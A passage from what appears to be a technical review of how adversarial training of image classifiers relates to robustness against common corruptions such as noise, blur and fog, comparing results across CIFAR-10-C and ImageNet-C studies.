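| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
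| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Mean of 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The means are equal because adversarial training had large effects on individual perturbations that happened to cancel, so "independent" is the wrong word for this result. The average depends on which perturbations are in the set. If noise counted three times and blur four times, as in ImageNet-C, and contrast and brightness once each, PGD training would raise the average from 0.82 to 0.91.

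Robustness to blur improved a great deal here, unlike in the test by Rusak and colleagues. Perhaps a network with five broad classes loses less by ignoring fine detail, since telling a bird from a fish takes less of it than telling apart the many dog breeds in ImageNet.

The evidence for independence is better when networks are trained on common perturbations and tested on adversarial attacks. Laugros and colleagues trained a network on all ten perturbations, which raised its mean score from 0.85 to 0.97. Under white-box PGD it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.42 for the PGD-trained one. Under black-box PGD it scored 0.73, the same as the ordinary network. Rusak and colleagues had found a benefit against attacks with a budget of a quarter of an intensity level. The budgets here ranged from about 1 to 13 levels, which may explain why no benefit appeared.

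### When resisting one attack means failing another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some conflicts are unavoidable in a simple task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct class with probability, say, 95%, and many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02 for class +1 or −0.02 for class −1. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the class, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time.

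An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by that amount. This changes the average sum of the weak features for class +1 from 200 to −200, but it can't flip the sign of the strong feature. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 2, meaning that the sizes of all the changes may add up to 2, can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2, so the weak features remain reliable.

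No classifier can resist both attacks, even if it uses both kinds of feature. Suppose the first attacker reverses the weak features of inputs from class +1, and the second reverses the strong feature of inputs from class −1. Both groups now have a strong feature that usually points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. Their distributions are identical, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. Averaged over the two attacks, the error rate is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

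The same task produces nearly the same conflict between $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts. The attacker who uses rotations and shifts moves the strong feature to another position, hiding it among the weak ones.

On real images the conflict was milder. On CIFAR-10, separate networks reached 71.0% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack and 66.2% under an $\ell_1$ attack. One network that matched both would score at most 66.2% against an attacker free to choose either. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on whichever attack was worse for each image, and it scored 61.1%. The network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone scored 16.4%, so most of its weakness came from never having trained on $\ell_1$ attacks. Only the gap of about five points between 61.1% and 66.2% could reflect a real conflict, and it could also reflect shortcomings of the training.

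Training on several attacks worked less well on MNIST. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together learned a pixel threshold that blocks small $\ell_\infty$ changes. Below the threshold the gradient is zero, so gradient-based $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks failed and the network appeared robust to them. Attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. PGD training had caused gradient masking, but only against attacks measured by norms other than $\ell_\infty$.

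These are all worst-case attacks, so the proof does not show that a network trained on them must do badly in fog. Tramèr and Boneh left the connection with common corruptions open. Their example does explain how a feature can be reliable under one kind of change and useless under another. Yin and colleagues proposed the same thing about fine and broad patterns.

### Average and worst-case interference inside a network

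More recent work looks for the cause of adversarial perturbations in how networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In a plane, for instance, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. These overlaps cause interference, so when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too.

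Interference can explain why average and worst-case performance differ so much. As with pixel changes in a linear score, random effects mostly cancel, but an attacker can make them all add up. Ordinary training only has to keep the total small in typical cases.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduced superposition in small artificial networks. Their evidence from a ResNet-18 was consistent with this but indirect, because nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real network. If robustness requires less superposition, a robust network can represent fewer features, which might explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

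Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, directly compared robustness to attacks with robustness to corruptions. They trained vision transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and forced the information for its 10 classes through a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. The table gives percentage accuracy, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 for the attack.

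| Dimensions | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |

As the layer narrowed, accuracy on corrupted images fell by 27 points but stayed at 85% to 87% of clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity, because if it were, accuracy under attack would have fallen too.

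The result shows that a network can become much better at handling corruptions while remaining almost defenceless against attacks. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated, because accuracy under attack started at 13.8% and had little room to fall. The result also fits poorly with the idea that superposition is the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Narrowing the layer from 10 dimensions to 2 raised the average overlap between classes from 0.12 to 0.61, yet attacks succeeded almost as often when the overlap was 0.12. None of the networks was adversarially trained, so the experiment cannot show what happens to corruption robustness when a network becomes hard to attack.

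## Third view: transfer depends on the size of the training perturbation

On the third view, adversarial training can help with common corruptions, but only if its perturbations are much smaller than those used for security. Kireev and colleagues argued in 2021 that earlier studies had missed this because they tested published networks without tuning the perturbation size for corruptions. Rusak and colleagues, for example, found large drops in accuracy on ImageNet-C, but one of the networks they tested had been trained with perturbations of size 16/255.

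### Accuracy at different budgets

On CIFAR-10-C, the ResNet-18 of Kireev and colleagues reached 74.6% accuracy with ordinary training and 82.7% with adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255. At the usual budget of 8/255 it reached only 73.8%, so a study that tried only that budget would have found no benefit. The best $\ell_2$ budget, 0.1, gave 83.4%.

An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than half an intensity level. A single gradient step is enough to train against such small attacks, so training time rose only from 0.8 to 1.3 hours. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 95.1% to 93.6%.

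The table gives percentage accuracy on some of the corruptions for a range of $\ell_2$ budgets. RobustBench's budget is 0.5.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
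| Motion blur | 79.1 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Mean of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

The best budget varies greatly between corruptions. It is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, while performance on fog and contrast drops even at 0.01. With a budget of 1, the network is still 31 points better than the ordinary network on Gaussian noise, but it has lost more than 30 points each on fog and contrast, and its mean is slightly below the ordinary network's.

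Small budgets also improved calibration on corrupted images, where the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy fell from 16.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The gap rose from 2.9 to 3.7 points on clean images.

### Other experiments on the budget

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 1/255 to 12/255, in steps of 1/255, in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022). Their ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C peaked at 82.0% with a budget of 2/255, then fell to 75.5% at 8/255 and 69.4% at 12/255. A larger network showed the same pattern.

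Even the 12/255 network scored higher than their ordinary ResNet-18, which scored 66.0%. But the ordinary network had trained for a quarter as many epochs and classified only 85.6% of clean images correctly, about ten points fewer than the one Kireev and colleagues used. This makes the comparison with ordinary training less reliable than the comparison between budgets.

Kireev and colleagues attribute the fall at larger budgets to the loss of clean accuracy, which carries over to corrupted images. This is probably only part of the reason. Between 2/255 and 8/255, the ResNet-18 trained by Sridhar and colleagues lost 4.2 points of accuracy on clean images but 6.5 on corrupted ones. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that the network's units also play a role. Many units switch on only when their input is positive, so a corruption can flip a unit whose input is close to zero. In their small-budget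 networks, the average input to the last layer of these units was further from zero. However, this is a correlation, and they did not test whether moving these inputs would change accuracy.

Training at the usual perturbation size of 8/255 is not always harmful. A network trained at that size and tested by Ford and colleagues gained more than four points on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's architecture and training settings, so the best perturbation size evidently depends on the network too.

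The dataset also matters. *CTBENCH* (2024) compared MNIST networks trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 and found that the budget made little difference on most MNIST-C corruptions. This is evidence against a general rule, although neither budget was small by CIFAR-10 standards, since even 0.1 is about 25 intensity levels.

If accuracy on corruptions first rises and then falls as the perturbation budget grows, a network's rank in adversarial robustness should be a poor predictor of its accuracy on corruptions. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ImageNet networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, including several trained against attacks at increasing budgets. Accuracy under PGD did not correlate with most of their other benchmarks. This result fits the third view, but it would also fit the claim that the two kinds of robustness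 are unrelated, because a rank correlation can't distinguish a rise followed by a fall from no relationship.

### How a small ball can help against large corruptions

Common corruptions are much larger than the best training budget. Kireev and colleagues measured the average $\ell_2$ distance between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which ranged from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the most severe brightness change. Even 0.43 is more than four times the size of the largest perturbation allowed by a training budget of 0.1.

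Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, proved that a network whose loss barely changes within a certain distance of its training images will also do well on shifted data, given enough training images. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, the theorem covers shifts up to half that distance, which is half an intensity level per pixel value with a training budget of 1/255. They note that the bound becomes meaningless for large shifts, but report that adversarial training improved accuracy on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

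The distance formula behind the first view suggests why a small shift in the decision boundary might make a large difference, even when the whole noise vector is much longer than the shift. If a flat boundary is 0.1 from an image, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ crosses it 16% of the time. If training moves the boundary to 0.2, the noise crosses it only 2.3% of the time. Kireev and colleagues think a similar mechanism may apply to other corruptions, but they acknowledge that these are more complicated than Gaussian noise.

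They also tested a simpler explanation. For very small budgets, adversarial training has roughly the same effect as penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. When they used this penalty directly, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose only to about 78%, a gain less than half as large as that from adversarial training.

### Overfitting to one noise level

Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training also differ in what they minimise. For a single image $x$ with label $y$, the two losses are

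$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Gaussian augmentation reduces the average loss over noisy copies of an image, while adversarial training reduces the worst-case loss. They also cover different regions. Nearly all Gaussian noise of a given strength has about the same length (2.77 for $\sigma = 0.05$ on a CIFAR-10 image), so Gaussian augmentation trains the network on a thin shell around each image. It does not directly limit the loss inside the shell, where the clean image and mildly noisy copies lie. Adversarial training limits the highest loss anywhere in a solid ball, including at the clean image in its centre.

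Kireev and colleagues trained a network only on noisy images with $\sigma = 0.05$ and measured its average loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and higher on either side. The network had adapted to noise of that strength and did worse even when there was less noise, which they call "σ-overfitting".

Leaving half of the images in each batch clean largely fixed the problem. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. The network now also trained on the clean images at the centre of the shell, so it could no longer treat every image as noisy. The best noise level also rose, from 0.05 to 0.1, so the 4.5-point gain on CIFAR-10-C reflects stronger noise as well as the mixing in of clean images.

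The effect was larger on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes with 224-by-224 images. When every training image was noisy, even the weakest noise tested, $\sigma = 0.001$, lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 46.7%. With half the images clean, accuracy rose to 55.2%. Some overfitting remained, since the loss at $\sigma = 0.2$ was about 1.6 times the loss at $\sigma = 0.45$.

Adversarial training did not have this problem. Mixing in clean images brought no benefit, as one would expect if training on the worst case in a ball already covers the clean image at its centre.

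### Measuring distance as a network does

The $\ell_2$ norm is a poor measure of how much a corruption matters. At the highest severity, brightness changes move a CIFAR-10 image further than fog does (12.95 against 10.20), yet fog causes many more errors. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares the features that a network computes from two images:

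$$d(x,x')^2 = \sum_{l} \alpha_l\,\lVert \phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, and $\alpha_l$ is that layer's weight. On this measure, an image with severe fog is 0.33 from the clean image, and one with severe brightness is only 0.13 from it.

Finding the worst image within an LPIPS budget is slow because the distance depends on a neural network. Kireev and colleagues avoid this search by adding perturbations to the outputs of several layers, each with its own $\ell_2$ budget. They drop the requirement that some real image would produce those outputs, so one gradient step is enough. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for an earlier perceptual method.

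This variant, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, against 83.4% for the best $\ell_2$ training. Results varied by only about 0.2 points across three runs, so the gain may be real, but most of it came from the three noise corruptions. On the other 12, RLAT averaged 84.0% and $\ell_2$ training 83.8%.

RLAT was more useful when combined with other methods. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of edited copies of each image, scored 86.6% alone and 88.5% with RLAT. Adding a penalty for differences between the predictions for the edited copies raised these scores to 88.6% without RLAT and 89.6% with it, the highest of any combination. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from AugMix, with a smaller contribution from RLAT.

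### ImageNet and separate statistics

On ImageNet-100, the gains from adversarial training alone were much smaller. Ordinary training scored 47.5% on corrupted images, the best $\ell_\infty$ network 47.7%, the best $\ell_2$ network 48.4% and RLAT 48.8%. The $\ell_2$ network was slightly worse than the ordinary one at the two lowest severities and 2.5 points better at the highest. Kireev and colleagues do not report repeated runs on this dataset, so the $\ell_2$ network's overall gain of 0.9 points could be due to chance.

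Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget at least reduces accuracy very little on clean ImageNet-100 images. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 classified 79.0% of these images correctly after ordinary training, 79.3% after adversarial training at a budget of 0.25, and 69.9% at a budget of 3.

The best evidence of a benefit on full ImageNet comes from AdvProp, a method introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019). AdvProp changes how batch normalisation handles attacked images. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a feature's average over the batch and divides by its spread. If a feature averages 2 on clean images and 6 on attacked ones, the layer subtracts 4 in a mixed batch with equal numbers of each. This centres the clean images at −2 and the attacked ones at +2,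 instead of both at 0.

AdvProp gives each kind of image its own normalisation layers and shares the rest of the network. In each training step, it:

1. attacks a batch of clean images, using the layers for attacked images;
2. passes the clean batch through the network with the clean layers, and the attacked batch with the others;
3. adds the two losses and updates the network.

After training, only the clean layers are used. Xie and colleagues tested budgets from 1/255 to 4/255 on eight sizes of EfficientNet, a family of image networks. AdvProp reduced the mean corruption error of all eight by 2.1 to 7.0 points. On the two largest, they also tested ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with shared normalisation layers. The table gives mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C.

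| Network | Ordinary training | Clean and attacked images, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B6 | 60.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |

More than half of the improvement appeared without the separate layers, so adversarial training itself can help on full ImageNet. Xie and colleagues note that earlier studies used a perturbation budget of 16/255 with smaller or older networks. Because Xie and colleagues changed both the budget and the networks, their results can't show how much the budget contributed. On clean images, the smallest EfficientNet did best with a budget of 1/255 and the largest with 4/255, which suggests that larger networks can benefit from stronger attacks.

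*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) also trained a network on clean and attacked images together, with a separate mode for clean images. Accuracy rose from 64.5% to 69.5% on ImageNet-C and from 82.6% to 83.4% on clean images. The five-point gain on ImageNet-C is much larger than the gain of less than one point on ImageNet-100, but the methods involve more than a smaller perturbation budget.

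They also take more computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp greatly increases the computation needed for training, and that simply cutting the number of epochs to compensate severely reduced its accuracy.

Kireev and colleagues tested AdvProp with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. It scored 82.9%, barely more than the 82.7% of ordinary $\ell_\infty$ training at 1/255, but its errors were on different corruptions. AdvProp kept 88.2% accuracy on fog, almost the same as the ordinary network, while $\ell_2$ training lowered it to 77.5%. On Gaussian noise, AdvProp was about six points worse than $\ell_2$ training.

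### Small perturbations and misleading backgrounds

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) examines small budgets for a different kind of change in the data. It considers classifiers that learn misleading cues. For instance, if most water birds in the training pictures appear over water, a network may learn to recognise the water and then fail on a water bird over land. Earlier research had found that adversarial training can make this problem worse.

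Wang and colleagues looked for exceptions at smaller budgets, using a linear classifier with one core feature (the bird) and one misleading feature (the background). They trained a classifier, used it to perturb the training data, trained a second classifier on the result, and tested it on data where the background gave no information about the class. Small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations could improve accuracy if the background was only moderately correlated with the class. With a strong correlation, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the background did.

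Suppose, for example, that the core feature averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, and the background feature usually averages +1 and −1. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.5 pulls both features towards zero, to magnitudes of 1.5 and 0.5. The core feature was twice as strong as the background and is now three times as strong, so the second classifier benefits more from relying on it. If the background were the stronger feature, the same perturbation would favour the background.

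These experiments support the idea that adversarial training can help or harm depending on the data and the perturbation. They are weak evidence about common corruptions because they used linear classifiers on artificial data and did not involve noise, blur or weather.

### Was the budget chosen on the test?

Kireev and colleagues chose their training perturbation sizes by accuracy on the same 15 corruptions they used for the final scores. Other researchers had done this too, but it can make a method look better than it would be on new corruptions.

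They therefore repeated the choice using the four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich had set aside for tuning. Across three methods and two datasets, they got the same budget in five of six cases. The exception was $\ell_\infty$ training on ImageNet-100, where the test accuracy didn't change, so choosing on the test corruptions had made almost no difference to the scores. But the four tuning corruptions are similar to the test ones (they include speckle noise and Gaussian blur), so the check doesn't show that the chosen budget would suit an unfamiliar kind of corruption.

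### What a smaller budget does not fix

About two thirds of the gain from $\ell_2$ training on CIFAR-10-C came from the three noise corruptions. On the other 12 corruptions, $\ell_2$ training raised average accuracy from 80.1% to 83.8%.

Gaussian augmentation with half the images clean did better overall than $\ell_2$ adversarial training, with 85.0% against 83.4%. Kireev and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, and training on it also helps with similar noise. Without the three noise corruptions, Gaussian augmentation averages 83.9%, practically the same as $\ell_2$ training. Adversarial training can therefore match well-tuned Gaussian augmentation on the remaining corruptions, but does not beat it. On ImageNet-100, Gaussian augmentation led by almost seven points overall, though its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower.

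The losses on fog and contrast are a more serious problem for the third view. They shrink as the budget shrinks, but $\ell_2$ training at 0.1 still lowered accuracy by 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast. Choosing the budget by average accuracy means accepting these losses in exchange for larger gains elsewhere, which would be a bad choice for a camera that often works in fog.

For weather, the kind of perturbation may matter more than its size. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained networks to recognise traffic signs in images to which a learned model had added realistic weather. These networks recognised signs obscured by snow and rain better than networks trained with ordinary adversarial training or AugMix. Searching for the most harmful weather the model could generate worked best, but adding random weather did almost as well with less computation.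 The method presumably helps only with the kinds of weather the model covers.

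## Where the views part, and the evidence on each point

The three views differ more over how to interpret the experiments than over what the experiments found. They disagree about to what extent lower accuracy on clean images explains the results on corrupted ones, which part of ALP made its predictions more stable, and whether results from a few small networks hold for hundreds of networks and for real photographs.

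### Dividing by clean accuracy

An adversarially trained network that does badly on corrupted images may be a worse classifier overall. The easiest way to correct for this is to divide its accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. Laugros and colleagues scored their perturbations this way, and *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) uses the same kind of ratio for other changes in the test data.

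The table applies the ratio to three comparisons. The ImageNet-C figures come from Rusak and colleagues, and the ResNet-18 figures from Kireev and colleagues, who trained with a small $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1. The last pair comes from *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) and averages results from four CIFAR-10 networks of different designs.

| Test and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Ratio |
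|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 75.2 | 39.2 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 60.5 | 29.1 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | Adversarial, small budget | 93.6 | 83.4 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10-C, mean of four | Ordinary | 94.6 | 71.0 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10-C, mean of four | Adversarial | 82.7 | 72.8 | 0.88 |

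Correcting for clean accuracy removes most of the harm on ImageNet-C. If the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had kept the ordinary network's ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, it would have scored 31.5% on corrupted images. Its lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for 7.7 of the 10.1 points it lost, leaving 2.4. The small-budget gain on CIFAR-10-C needs no correction, because clean accuracy fell while corrupted accuracy rose.

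But the ratio can overstate a network's robustness. A network that guesses at random would have a perfect ratio of 1. In the last two rows, the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.88, almost as high as the small-budget network's 0.89, but accuracy on corrupted images rises by only 1.8 points. Most of the improvement in the ratio comes from a smaller denominator. Someone who needs a classifier for bad weather would be better served by 83.4% accuracy on corrupted images than by 72.8%, even if the ratios are similar.

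The average also hides large differences between corruptions. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the ratio is 0.10 on fog and 0.88 on pixelation. For the ordinary network, both are about 0.6. Fog and contrast, two of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, determine which network has the higher average ratio. Without them, the adversarially trained network does, at 0.54 against 0.51.

### What a weaker ordinary network would score

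A deeper problem with the ratio is that ordinary networks with lower clean accuracy don't lose the same proportion of it to corruption. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly but only about 21% of corrupted ones, judging by ResNet-50's mean corruption error, which gives a ratio of about 0.37. A ratio of 0.48 therefore looks poor next to ResNet-50's 0.52 but good for a network that classifies only 60.5% of clean images correctly.

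Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a better correction. They plotted accuracy on a changed test set against accuracy on the standard one for 78 ordinary ImageNet networks, and fitted a line. If $\beta(a)$ is the accuracy the line predicts for a network with standard accuracy $a$, the effective robustness of network $f$ is

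$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

The line is straight only after each accuracy $a$ is converted to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, as *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) explains. This conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

A network can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice if the special training lowered its accuracy on both test sets, but lowered it on the changed set by less than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, $\tau$, as how much more accurate the network is on the changed test set than the same network without the special training. A useful method should make both measures positive.

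A line through AlexNet and the ordinary ResNet-50 predicts about 24% accuracy on ImageNet-C for a network with 60.5% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, so its effective robustness is about +5 points and its relative robustness is −10. The +5 is only a rough estimate, because two networks are too few to establish a trend and AlexNet has a very different design. Still, it supports the opposite conclusion from the ratio. Adversarial training may well have made this network lose less accuracy to corruption than an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy would, while leaving it less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary ResNet-50.

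For fog, by contrast, the evidence strongly supports the second view. AlexNet classifies 18.1% of foggy images correctly and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 5.8%. The ResNet-50 does better than AlexNet on clean images, so a difference in clean accuracy can't explain the gap.

For noise, there may be no trend between clean and corrupted accuracy to use for a correction. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of variation in corrupted accuracy that clean accuracy explains ($R^2$) among CIFAR-10 networks. The figures for ordinary networks come from earlier work.

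| Corruption | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Fog | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Contrast | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| JPEG compression | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Shot noise | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.84 |

An ordinary network's clean accuracy does not predict its robustness to Gaussian noise. The large gains on noise from adversarial training are therefore unlikely to be a side effect of a change in clean accuracy. This supports the first view on noise, where its theory is strongest.

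A direct test would compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones that are equally inaccurate. An easy way to make an ordinary network less accurate is to train it on fewer images. Taori and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on as little as one thirty-second of the training images, which lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on a newly collected ImageNet test set. For this test, researchers would train ordinary ResNet-50s on ever smaller fractions until one fell to 60.5% clean accuracy, then compare it with the adversarially trained network on each of the 15 corruptions, using several training runs of each. If the ordinary network also scored about 6% on fog, low clean accuracy would explain the result. AlexNet's 18.1% suggests that the ordinary network would score higher than 6%.

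### Which ingredient steadied ALP's predictions?

ALP differs from ordinary training in at least three ways. It trains the network on adversarial images, penalizes differences between the logits for the clean and adversarial versions of an image, and shrinks the logits. Any of these might have caused the 41% fall in flip probability on Tiny ImageNet-P.

Smaller logits are the least likely cause, since halving every logit changes no prediction. Training that restrains confidence could still change the order of the logits indirectly, but label smoothing, a related method, does little for corruptions. In *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had a mean corruption error of 75.2 on ImageNet-C, against 76.7 with ordinary training and 72.8 with AugMix. The label-smoothed network's clean accuracy was also 0.9 points higher than the ordinary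 network's, which may account for some of the small gain. This evidence is indirect, because label smoothing does not limit the size of the logits and the score measures errors instead of flips.

The evidence for the adversarial images is much better. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how often predictions flipped on CIFAR-10-P, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-P, after adversarial training without a pairing penalty. The flip probability fell for all four networks, and the mean fell from 4.3% to 2.2%, a relative fall of 49%. Adversarial images alone therefore did at least as much as ALP had done, though on a different dataset.

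More accurate networks usually flip their predictions less often, but better clean accuracy cannot be the reason here, because these networks' clean error rose from 5.4% to 17.3%. The steadier predictions also did not make the networks much more accurate in bad conditions, as the ratio table showed. ALP's unusual combination of steady predictions and modest accuracy therefore seems to be a general effect of adversarial training.

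### Pairing without an attack

The pairing penalty might still help. One can test it on its own by pairing an image with a randomly altered copy, as stability training does. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) wanted to stop networks from changing their answers because of differences people can't see. In one of their examples, two neighbouring video frames look identical, but a network's score for "fox" is 27% on one and 63% on the other.

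Their loss has two parts:

$$L_0(x;\theta) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

$L_0$ is the ordinary classification loss, $x'$ is the image with Gaussian noise added, and $D$ measures how far the predicted probabilities for the two copies differ. The loss pushes the network to make similar predictions for both copies, but has no term for classifying the noisy copy correctly. The loss for the released ALP networks had the same structure, with an attack in place of the noise. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.

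Zheng and colleagues left out the classification loss on noisy images because including it had hurt performance. In ranking similar images, a network scored 7,312 with neither method, 6,300 with plain Gaussian augmentation ($\sigma = 0.1$), and 7,368 with stability training.

Stabilising an Inception network by fine-tuning only its last layers left its ImageNet accuracy on clean images practically unchanged, at 77.9%. Accuracy on heavily compressed JPEG images rose from 61.1% to 67.9%, but with milder compression the gain was only 0.6 points. JPEG compression produces blocks and smears that look little like Gaussian noise, so the benefit carried over to a different kind of distortion.

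This is good evidence that pairing with random copies can help, but not that the pairing itself caused the improvement, because the classification experiment had no arm that used noise without pairing. The result also fits poorly with the tiny improvement Hendrycks and Dietterich found when they tried stability training on ImageNet-P.

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) came closer to the comparison needed in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*. They started with a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and trained it for ten more epochs with one kind of altered image, used either for pairing or as ordinary extra training data.

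With Gaussian noise, the best network trained on noisy images alone beat the best paired network near the noise level used to select them, but did worse at other levels. Results without pairing also varied far more with the settings. Training on images that had been shrunk and then enlarged lowered accuracy on JPEG images by nearly 10% even in the best case, whereas pairing with the same images did no harm.

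Laermann and colleagues repeated this with one-step FGSM attacks. Using attacked images as ordinary training data did not help, but pairing helped at every attack strength. Adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images did better than pairing at medium strengths but helped little at the lowest. Pairing with Gaussian noise also raised accuracy under FGSM somewhat. FGSM is a weak attack, so, as they acknowledge, none of this shows real adversarial robustness.

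This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra penalty, because the paired networks were also trained without a classification loss on the altered images. That second difference may explain why pairing was so much safer.

### The consistency loss in AugMix

AugMix has the best-known ablation of a pairing penalty on common corruptions. It makes each altered image in three steps:

1. Run the image through three separate chains of one to three random edits, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours.
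2. Average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original in a random proportion.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed edits that overlap with the test corruptions, including changes of contrast and brightness. The network receives the original and two altered copies, and a consistency loss penalises differences between its three predictions. With $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the predicted probabilities and $M$ for their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

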